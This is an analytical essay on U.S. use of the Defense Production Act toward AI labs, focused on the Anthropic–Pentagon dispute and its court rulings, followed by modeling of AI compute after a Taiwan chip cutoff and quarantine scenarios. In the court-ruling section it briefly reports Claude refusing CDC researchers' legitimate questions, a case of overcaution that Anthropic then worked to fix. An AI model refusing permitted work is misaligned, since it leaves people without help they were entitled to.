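The U.S. government first used the Defense Production Act (DPA) on AI labs in peacetime. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the Commerce Department any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, probably more than any developer had used by then. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

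The legal basis was section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether industry can meet defense needs. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

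The requirement lasted less than fifteen months before the new president ended it with one signature. It is a small counterexample to the ratchet effect, though this was an easy case for repeal, since he had campaigned on it. No court decided whether Congress had meant the act to cover software.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The second attempt was much rougher. The best record of it is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

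American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. After delivering the model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it off or read what officers typed into it. In that respect the Pentagon had more control over Claude than Ukraine had over Starlink.

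Anthropic kept a contract clause, its usage policy for the Pentagon, which allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company had no technical way to enforce the policy.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, concerning autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that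 existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Three days in February

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the DPA to declare it essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions. It was odd to threaten both, since the first treats Anthropic as a security risk and the second treats it as essential.

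Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He also threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defense. Neither man invoked the DPA.

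OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. American strikes on Iran began within a day, and the military used Claude in that war too, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Afterwards, on March 2, Michael finished a four-page memorandum describing Anthropic as a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

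### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes at once: section 3252 of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the first before Lin and the second before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, filing both cases on March 9.

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. By then the government had conceded that the company could not reach into a deployed model, and argued instead that it might "poison" a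 future version. Lin also reasoned that Hegseth could hardly have believed Anthropic was a saboteur when he had treated it as essential three days earlier by threatening to use the DPA.

Anthropic lost one claim that matters for the forecast. The company cited *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case, to argue that Trump had no legal authority to make every agency stop using Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump had clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he might have. *Youngstown* dealt with a president who took over private plants, so it is much less help to a company complaining that the government has stopped buying from it.

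The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation, two to one.

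Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the two rulings can both stand. The majority accepted that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but it read FASCSA as requiring only a reasonable belief that the product could fail the government, whatever the developer intended. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought both laws required malice.

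The majority's evidence for that belief is thin compared with the record before Lin. It pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused researchers' questions, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it on a fix. The majority also relied on a claim that the company had objected to a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a better argument for the government, which is that a supplier able to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk in wartime even if it means no harm. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar contractors from using Anthropic.

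Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government only had to win once, so contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work are still exposed despite Lin's decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in a filing that called the designation a "sham process," according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

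Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a broader ban than the two restrictions in the court record. He may have meant the commercial terms that apply to contractors. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but Lin's orders kept most of the measures from taking effect. Anthropic had gone public on November 19 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

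### Could the DPA have forced the change?

No court has answered this question, because Hegseth never gave the order. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, distinguished a demand for the existing model from a demand for a different one. The facts in Lin's ruling allow further analysis of each demand.

If Hegseth had ordered Claude Gov as it was, without the two contractual limits, the government would have had a decent case. Title I covers services as well as goods, and the DPA defines services to include any effort needed to develop or use a critical technology. Anthropic would not have had to write any code and would have lost only its customer's promise to observe the limits.

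Anthropic's best reply comes from the Commerce Department's regulations on rated orders, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment," as long as the supplier treats its customers alike. The two limits had been in the Pentagon's version of the usage policy from the beginning, so they look like established terms. The government would answer that Anthropic had already rewritten its policy for this customer, which suggests the terms were negotiable. The rule also applies "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so the department could have told Anthropic to accept the order anyway. The company would then have had to argue that the statute gives the president power over when and to whom it delivers, but not over the conditions of use. A court could reasonably accept or reject that argument.

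A demand for a different model is harder to defend. Dropping a contract clause would not remove refusals that come from training. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it would have to train a replacement. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic has never sold a Claude trained for autonomous killing.

The government could point out that the statute covers anyone the president finds capable of filling an order, whether or not they already sell the product. General Motors' production of ventilators is a partial precedent, but GM was willing to make them, so it didn't show what happens when a company refuses. Anthropic would also argue that its decisions about what Claude will and won't say are its own speech, which the First Amendment protects from government compulsion. That argument is untested for a model that only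 soldiers would use.

Compulsion would also be harder to enforce at an AI company. A steel company's managers could keep the mills running under an order they resented, but training a frontier model depends on the judgment of researchers, who could resign or do the work badly. A judge would have trouble telling whether bad work came from reluctance or an honest failure.

### What the Iran war brought out of the DPA

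The government did use the DPA several times after the war with Iran began, for other purposes.

| Date | Purpose | Part of the act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Make AI developers report large training runs | Title VII, information demands | In force until January 2025 |
| February 2026 | Make Anthropic drop its limits on Claude | Presumably Title I | Threat only |
| April 2026 | Expand oil, gas and other energy capacity | Title III | Trump signed five determinations |
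| June 2026 | Munitions and their supply chains | Title VII, voluntary agreements, judging by the wording | Trump signed a finding |
| October 2026 | Expand oil production, refining and transport | Title III | Trump signed a memorandum |

In his June memorandum to Hegseth, Trump found that conditions existed that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). This wording comes from section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which a president must satisfy before officials can set up a voluntary agreement. The memorandum looks like a step toward letting arms makers coordinate, but it did not order them to make anything.

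The October oil memorandum was less of a turning point than headlines suggested. Its finding matches the one in the April petroleum determination word for word, according to National Law Review's *President Finds Petroleum Capacity Essential to National Defense Under the DPA*. The April document went to the energy secretary and the October one to Hegseth. The October memorandum also waives some procedural steps, including notice to Congress for each action, and names no projects or sums. Both followed a national energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025, thirteen months before the war.

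None of the three wartime uses relied on the compulsory powers of Title I. Title III authorizes spending. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. Subsidies also attract political support. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money for a pipeline carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the law has become a general-purpose tool that lets presidents of both parties subsidize favored industries. That criticism fits the energy funding well but fits Anthropic's case poorly, since nobody was offering to subsidize the company.

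In November 2026, a report claimed that Pentagon officials had discussed using the DPA as leverage over Nvidia's board, but the Pentagon denied it. This is much weaker evidence than Hegseth's threat, which the government did not dispute in court. The DPA has no provision for choosing a company's directors, so officials could only have used it indirectly, by hinting at rated orders or allocation of Nvidia's chips if the board did not cooperate.

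The administration has also dealt with AI companies without using emergency law. On September 25 the government won its case for keeping Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Four days later Trump and six companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

### An act that expires on December 11

Most of the DPA runs until December 11, 2026, under the stopgap that Trump signed in September. As of November 20, Congress did not appear to have passed a longer extension. The outgoing Congress has little time left, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing risk that the Pentagon will have to be funded by a year-long stopgap. Such a bill could still extend the DPA, as the September stopgap did.

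A lapse during a crisis could remove powers including the one Hegseth threatened to use, but the protection for voluntary agreements, which Trump's June finding concerned, would survive.

The bill to modernize the act, H.R. 7688, would extend it to September 30, 2031. It would tie Title I to declared emergencies and loosen Title III. The Title III changes would raise the cap on unspent money in the DPA fund from $750 million to $2 billion and drop the requirement that Congress pass a law for some of the larger projects. As of mid-August, the Senate had no companion bill.

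The limit on Title I is weaker than it sounds, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation, and dozens are in force at any time. Under the new text, Hegseth would have needed Trump to connect Claude to one of these emergencies or declare another. The White House could have done this quickly, with some embarrassment, but it would have given Anthropic's lawyers something to challenge.

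### What a threat can prove

Biden and Trump disagreed about most of AI policy, but within 28 months both administrations had turned to the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute, in dealing with AI developers, though neither was fighting a great power. Trump revoked Biden's order as an overreach, and his defense secretary then threatened something far harsher. It therefore seems safe to assume that in a real war a cabinet member will suggest using the DPA in the first week.

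It is much less clear that officials would carry out a threat to compel a lab. In these years the government used the DPA only to ask for information, offer money and clear the way for companies to cooperate. Its one attempt to make a lab do something it had refused to do never went beyond a threat. Hegseth may have been bluffing, his lawyers may have told him that he would lose, or he may have decided that he no longer needed Claude. He had told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from," and OpenAI signed almost at once. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

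Gina Raimondo also threatened chipmakers with the DPA in 2021 and never used it, but only because most of them gave her enough of what she wanted. Counting the times a government has invoked emergency powers therefore understates their influence, while counting threats overstates it, since Anthropic defied Hegseth's threat and kept its two restrictions.

The Iran war is a poor test of what would have happened if the Pentagon had been desperate. Trump's order let the military use Claude for up to six more months, so it kept access to the model during the first months of fighting. In a Taiwan war that cut off new chips, every lab would be short of computing capacity, and a rival would find it harder to replace a lab that refused.

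Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, is the model that comes closest to having no substitute. Michael called it "a separate national security moment." In April, while the company was still under the FASCSA designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. Anthropic wanted to help with cyber defense, though, so officials did not have to decide how to respond to a refusal.

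## What losing Taiwan's chips would do to AI computing

An AI processor goes through three stages before it reaches a data center. A fab prints circuits onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies, a packaging plant joins the dies to memory, and assemblers build the finished chips into servers. Taiwan plays a large part in all three stages, so a chip cutoff could halt production of new AI computers at any one of them.

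### From wafer to server

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the first stage differ because they count different things. Bloomberg Economics, in a February report reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026), estimates that Taiwan has 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, and 31 percent of capacity for less advanced ones. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* says TSMC makes more than 90 percent of leading-edge chips, a figure that includes its plants abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the World Economic Forum in January that Taiwan makes 97 percent of high-end chips. Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, describes that figure as a slight overstatement.

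For AI chips, the high figures are closer to the truth. Analysts measure AI computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 processors that would have the same rated speed. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the largest sellers, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei 132,000. All except Huawei rely on TSMC, and those four companies account for 97 percent of the total.

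A packaging plant then mounts the dies and stacks of fast memory side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very dense connections, because an AI processor needs data faster than ordinary wiring can deliver it. The plant fixes the interposer to a base and tests the result. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS and does all of its advanced packaging in Asia. Most of the memory comes from South Korea, which a war over Taiwan would also threaten.

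The third stage, server assembly, involves many more companies. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, depends on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and AMD's rival system uses at least five Taiwanese packaging and server companies. Server assembly would probably be the easiest stage to move because it needs less specialized equipment than the other two.

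### What Arizona can and cannot make

TSMC's first Arizona fab has been producing chips in volume on a 4-nanometer process since the end of 2024. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. In July the fab produced some of the first American-made dies for Nvidia's GB300, an AI processor, but they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) had reported the same packaging gap earlier that month. The gap remained in December. After a chip cutoff, Arizona could keep making AI dies, but they would accumulate unpackaged.

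TSMC's target for volume production is the third quarter of 2027 at its second Arizona fab and the end of the decade at its third, according to tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that TSMC would start installing equipment in the third fab in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on December 4, as part of a plan for ten fabs and two packaging plants. President Trump told the crowd that the investment came to $365 billion. TSMC corrected the figure to $265 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *Инвестициите на TSMC в Аризона ще са 265 млрд. долара*, but the White House stood by Trump's number.

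Packaging capacity may take longer to replace than wafer production. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* describes a $2 billion agreement under which a factory in New York State will make interposers from the first half of 2028. The agreement does not cover bonding the dies and memory to the interposer, mounting the assembly or testing it. Intel also does advanced packaging and wants to attract TSMC's customers. But each interposer fits one processor design, so moving a chip to Intel in an emergency would probably require redesigning part of it and retesting it.

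American officials expect much more from these plants than independent analysts do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that the United States makes less than 2 percent of the cutting-edge chips it uses, and that the share will rise to 40 and then 50 percent. An industry forecast that Mickle cites puts the American share of all chips made worldwide at only 10 percent in 2030, about the same as in 2020, because other countries are building plants too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, doubt that the country will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

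### Stock and flow

The chips already in data centers are a stock, and the new chips that arrive each year are a flow. A chip cutoff stops most of the flow and leaves the stock running. A simple model shows how much that matters:

Stock next year = stock this year × (1 − failure rate) + new chips

In a normal year, "new chips" means everything the industry delivers. After a cutoff it means only what factories can finish without Taiwan. The example below starts with a complete cutoff on January 1, 2027, and rests on these assumptions:

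- *Starting stock: 53 million H100 equivalents.* The research group Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI found in October that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Applying that rate to the 4.5 million sold in the last quarter of 2025 adds 33 million during 2026.
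- *Growth without a cutoff: 2.5 times a year.* New chips would then come to about 83 million in 2027 and 206 million in 2028.
- *Failures: 9 percent a year.* SpaceDaily reports this rate from a Meta study of the processors behind its Llama model.
- *Supply without Taiwan: 1 million a year.* This is about double Huawei's pace at the end of 2025, and it allows nothing for Arizona.
- *No other damage.* Nobody bombs or sabotages a data center, and power and spare parts stay available.

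| Millions of H100 equivalents | No cutoff | Cutoff | Cutoff as share of no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 53 | 53 | 100% |
| End of 2027 (12 months) | 131 | 49 | 38% |
| End of 2028 (24 months) | 325 | 46 | 14% |

For the first year of the cutoff, the sum is 53 × 0.91 + 1, or about 49 million. Without the cutoff, it would be 53 × 0.91 + 83, or about 131 million. After two years of the cutoff, the world would have about 14 percent less computing power than at the start, and about 86 percent less than it had expected to have by then.

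The expected growth is the weakest part of the example. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the stock would reach 100 million at the end of 2027, well under the example's 131 million. TSMC is also short of capacity, which may slow sales even without a war. But even if sales stopped growing and stayed at their estimated rate for the last quarter of 2026, about 45 million a year, the stock would reach 93 million after one year and 130 million after two. A cutoff would therefore leave the world with roughly half the stock it would otherwise have after one year, and a third after two.

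The failure rate matters less than one might expect from the argument over it. The blogger Goedecke has collected evidence that chips are durable. Amazon's cloud division says it has never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020, and someone running a university cluster reports losing less than 20 percent in six years. That loss rate, under 4 percent a year, would leave about 51 million at the end of 2028. Skeptics quoted by SpaceDaily say AI chips realistically last only two or three years. If a third of them failed every year, about 25 million would be left.

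However, the short lifespan estimates are mostly about profitability. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton University's technology policy center, explains that in a data center with limited power, a working chip can become uneconomical because a newer one earns more from the same electricity. With no newer chips to buy, owners would keep the old ones running.

At a 9 percent failure rate, the world would need 4.8 million new H100 equivalents a year to keep the stock at 53 million. That is about a seventh of estimated sales for 2026 and nearly five times the supply in the example. An American packaging plant that could finish Arizona's dies would therefore matter even if it replaced only a small part of Taiwan's output.

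All of these numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and that rated speed is an imperfect guide to real performance. It counts chips when they are delivered, but some aren't used until months later. If the lag is one quarter, about 11 million of the 53 million would still be uninstalled at the cutoff, so the computing power in use would rise for a few months afterward.

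### Who holds the machines

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The labs that use this computing power often own very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers ownership, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use by five labs. The smaller holdings in the table come from longform.social, which reposted Epoch's data.

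| End of 2025, millions of H100 equivalents | Owned | Used by the company's own lab |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | no estimate |
| Meta | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | just over 1 | no estimate |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 |
| xAI | about 0.55 in its two Colossus sites | 0.6 |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 | no estimate |

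The five labs together used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million chips running at the time. The rest did other work, such as choosing which ads and posts people see and serving the cloud companies' many smaller customers.

A cutoff would end the growth in computing power that AI labs plan around. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company expected its data centers to grow from 1.9 gigawatts of power in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. Labs could still train models after a cutoff, since a lab with 1 million H100 equivalents can run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

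Labs would also have to divide fewer chips between training and paying customers. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving users. A lab with 1 million chips split the same way would have 910,000 after a year without new ones. If customers used its models 50 percent more, serving them would take 750,000 chips and leave 160,000 for research and training, less than a third of what its researchers had before. Better software would reduce the loss by getting more work from each chip. The lab could also raise its prices or turn customers away, though it would then have less money for research.

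Military demand looks small beside these numbers, at least at first. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one xAI data center and all of another, which holds about 300,000 H100 equivalents. That is at most $50,000 a year per H100 equivalent. At that price, the Pentagon's four $200 million contracts with the labs would pay for 16,000 of them for a year, or 0.03 percent of the stock. Spending a hundred times as much would take only 3 percent. The Pentagon would more likely run short of secure data centers that can handle classified work, and it might want those badly enough to push other customers out.

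### Who would get the remaining hours

AI chips are already scarce. At the Arizona ceremony on December 4, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to his customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," and AMD's Lisa Su asked him for more a few minutes later. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent in 2026, and said Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely causes.

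While the stock of AI chips is growing, a company that can't get chips this quarter can hope for some next year. After a cutoff, a lab could get more computing power only if another user gave some up, and cloud companies would have to decide which user. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also has its own lab, Google DeepMind, so any cut to Anthropic's share would look like an attack on a competitor. Cloud companies have also signed contracts to supply chips that would never arrive, so they would have to choose which customers to leave short.

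A government could let prices allocate scarce computing time. If the Pentagon wanted more, it could outbid everyone else, much as it paid for exclusive satellite images of Afghanistan in 2001. A lot of work that doesn't matter for defense, such as ranking Instagram posts, could give way first. I expect Washington would try this first, and if it worked, officials would have little need to take control of anything.

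Pressure for an official decision would come mostly from those who lost the bidding. Hospitals, universities and small companies would ask for a protected share, and labs would argue that their research was a matter of national defense. Some owners might also want an order, because the legal immunity in the Defense Production Act (DPA) would be useful to a cloud company facing legal claims from dozens of customers.

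Once officials began rationing computing time, they would have to rank uses that have no common measure, such as a hospital's software and a lab's next model. They would also be deciding which companies stayed at the frontier of AI, even if the order only set how many hours each could rent.

### The damage outside AI

Leaders would make these choices during an economic collapse. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, hired the consulting firm McKinsey to estimate what would happen if companies could not get chips from Taiwan. The report stayed confidential until Mickle described it in 2026. McKinsey estimated that American output would fall by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16 percent, or $2.8 trillion. Many of the largest American technology companies would have enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses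 broke down.

McKinsey has not published its method, so outsiders cannot check how it calculated lost output from missing chips. Biden administration officials encouraged the study while the administration was seeking subsidies for chip factories, and the industry stood to receive them. The administration and the industry both had reasons to welcome an alarming estimate, though none of this makes the estimate wrong.

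Bloomberg Economics modeled the damage from missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. In its published assumptions, factories that need chips cut production in line with the shortage. In a blockade, output of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60 percent, and output of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, and those declines reach 75 and 65 percent outside China.

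| Change in GDP in the first year | US–China war | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| Taiwan | −40% (assumed) | −12.5% |

The report models each crisis as lasting a full year for easier comparison, although it expects a blockade to end much sooner. It also assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland. Stockpiles could reduce the damage, but the damage could also be larger because the American estimate leaves out lost supplies of Chinese minerals and magnets. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, a war would cost the world more than 15 percent of its GDP.

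The estimated cost rose from about $10 trillion in the January 2024 edition, carried in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, to $10.6 trillion in 2026. *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported a study in June that projected global GDP would shrink by more than 8 percent and the European Union would lose about $2 trillion in the first year. The two main studies also differ on how long companies' inventories would last. McKinsey expected them to last for months, whereas Bloomberg Economics expected them to run down within weeks of a blockade.

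We can learn little about the labs from either study. Manufacturers that need ordinary chips would probably be the first to ask officials to allocate them, and AI would affect the crisis through the stock market. Bloomberg Economics warns that American markets and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI, and that a crash could push losses beyond its estimates. Labs that depend on investors might then need government help before the government had any need for the labs.

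### Does the United States or China lose more?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that a cutoff would hurt AI in the United States more than in China, because the American lead depends on Taiwanese chips that export controls already keep from China. They think China has more to gain by acting before factories in Arizona can finish their own AI chips, because a cutoff after that would slow American AI much less. But they think politics would matter more than AI in any decision to attack.

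Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees that Taiwan's chips now matter more to Washington than to Beijing. Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. Beijing would have little reason to impose such a rule if it were planning to seize TSMC for its chips.

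On the other hand, the United States already has large numbers of AI chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Huawei has become China's main source of AI chips, but its 132,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 amount to only about half a million a year. It will have trouble increasing that quickly without advanced lithography machines.

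The model allows a direct comparison of the two arguments. If the shares at the end of 2025 still hold at the end of 2026, the five big American companies would have about 38 million H100 equivalents and China about 2.7 million, a lead of 14 to 1. The comparison then favors China by assuming that Huawei's output doubles every year from its late-2025 pace, even though Bloomberg Economics expects a war to disrupt Chinese chipmaking as well. After a two-year cutoff, the American companies would have about 31 million and China about 8 million, a lead of less than 4 to 1. With the same Chinese output but no cutoff, the American companies would lead by about 28 to 1, though China could then buy some foreign chips too.

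So the United States would lose far more growth than China, but it would still be far ahead after two years. These figures also leave out China's loss of smuggled chips, nearly all of which ultimately come from Taiwan, and of the computing time that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which a war would probably cut off quickly. But Chinese labs have stayed within months of the American ones with a small fraction of their chips, so a 4 to 1 lead in hardware may be a smaller advantage than it sounds.

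The length of the cutoff would matter most. Over a few months, neither country's stock of AI chips would change much, and American officials could hardly claim that China was catching up. Over several years, Huawei's factories would keep adding chips while American data centers slowly lost them, which would give officials a much stronger argument for letting fewer organizations control the remaining American chips.

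## A quarantine or blockade of Taiwan without open war

If China used its coast guard or navy to restrict shipping, Taiwan's chip exports could shrink over weeks rather than stop in a day. Several research groups that have compared China's options expect it to try something like this before an invasion. The forecast that war would bring government control of AI therefore also has to account for a crisis in which there may be no fighting.

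### How a quarantine would work

*How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two scenarios. In the smaller one, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" that require every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan to file papers with Chinese customs first, and it gives shipping companies 48 hours' notice. Chinese officials never use the word "quarantine." Coast guard ships then patrol off one main port, board vessels that have not filed, and question their crews. The navy and air force stay in the background to discourage interference. If most companies comply, China starts withdrawing ships after about a week but leaves more around Taiwan than before the operation. The larger scenario uses far more ships and lasts over two weeks.

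China might not have to board many ships to enforce a quarantine. CSIS expects most shipping companies to comply under threat of fines and of losing access to the Chinese market. According to The Maritime Executive's *China’s Opening Salvo Against Taiwan Will Likely Be a Partial Blockade*, a quarantine would also probably disrupt China's own trade very little, whereas a blockade could frighten shipowners away from the Taiwan Strait, where most of the cargo is Chinese imports and exports.

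A blockade is legally an act of war, as Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the U.S. Pacific Fleet, said on a panel transcribed in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). But Beijing could describe almost anything it did around Taiwan as a domestic matter. In a CSIS survey, only 13 percent of American experts and 9 percent of Taiwanese experts were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine. The others did not necessarily expect it to stay out, but the experts were more doubtful about intervention against a quarantine than against a blockade or an invasion.

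A quarantine of ships would not directly stop chip exports, because finished chips leave Taiwan by air. It would endanger the fabs because their electricity depends on imported fuel. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen, 2025) describes the Energy Siege exercise, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, ran in summer 2025 with a research center at a Taiwanese university. Teams played China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and a group of other partners.

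In the first scenario, the China team quietly persuaded Qatar to delay some shipments of liquefied natural gas, spread rumors of blackouts and hoarding, and tampered with the computers that control Taiwan's power grid. No other team directly challenged China. The American team, modeling a Trump-style administration, offered to replace the missing gas within 24 to 72 hours if Taiwan invested more in the United States.

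### What the blockade games found

Lin, Hart and colleagues write in *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, the companion to the quarantine study, that a blockade is meant to break the will of Taiwan's people to resist. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), by another CSIS team, reports on 26 blockade wargames set in 2028, in which China declares a zone around Taiwan and requires ships entering it to stop at Chinese ports for inspection.

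The team ranked each side's possible actions on four levels. China could board ships with its coast guard, use submarines and mines, attack ships openly, or fight a wider war that included strikes on Taiwan. On the other side, Taiwan could keep its forces in its own waters or attack the Chinese forces stopping its ships. The United States could join the fighting near Taiwan, or also strike the Chinese mainland.

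In 21 games, the staff fixed both sides' levels in advance and played 20 weeks. Each week they worked out which merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan, and how much electricity the cargo could produce. The table shows six of these games, with electricity as a share of either demand or the level before the blockade.

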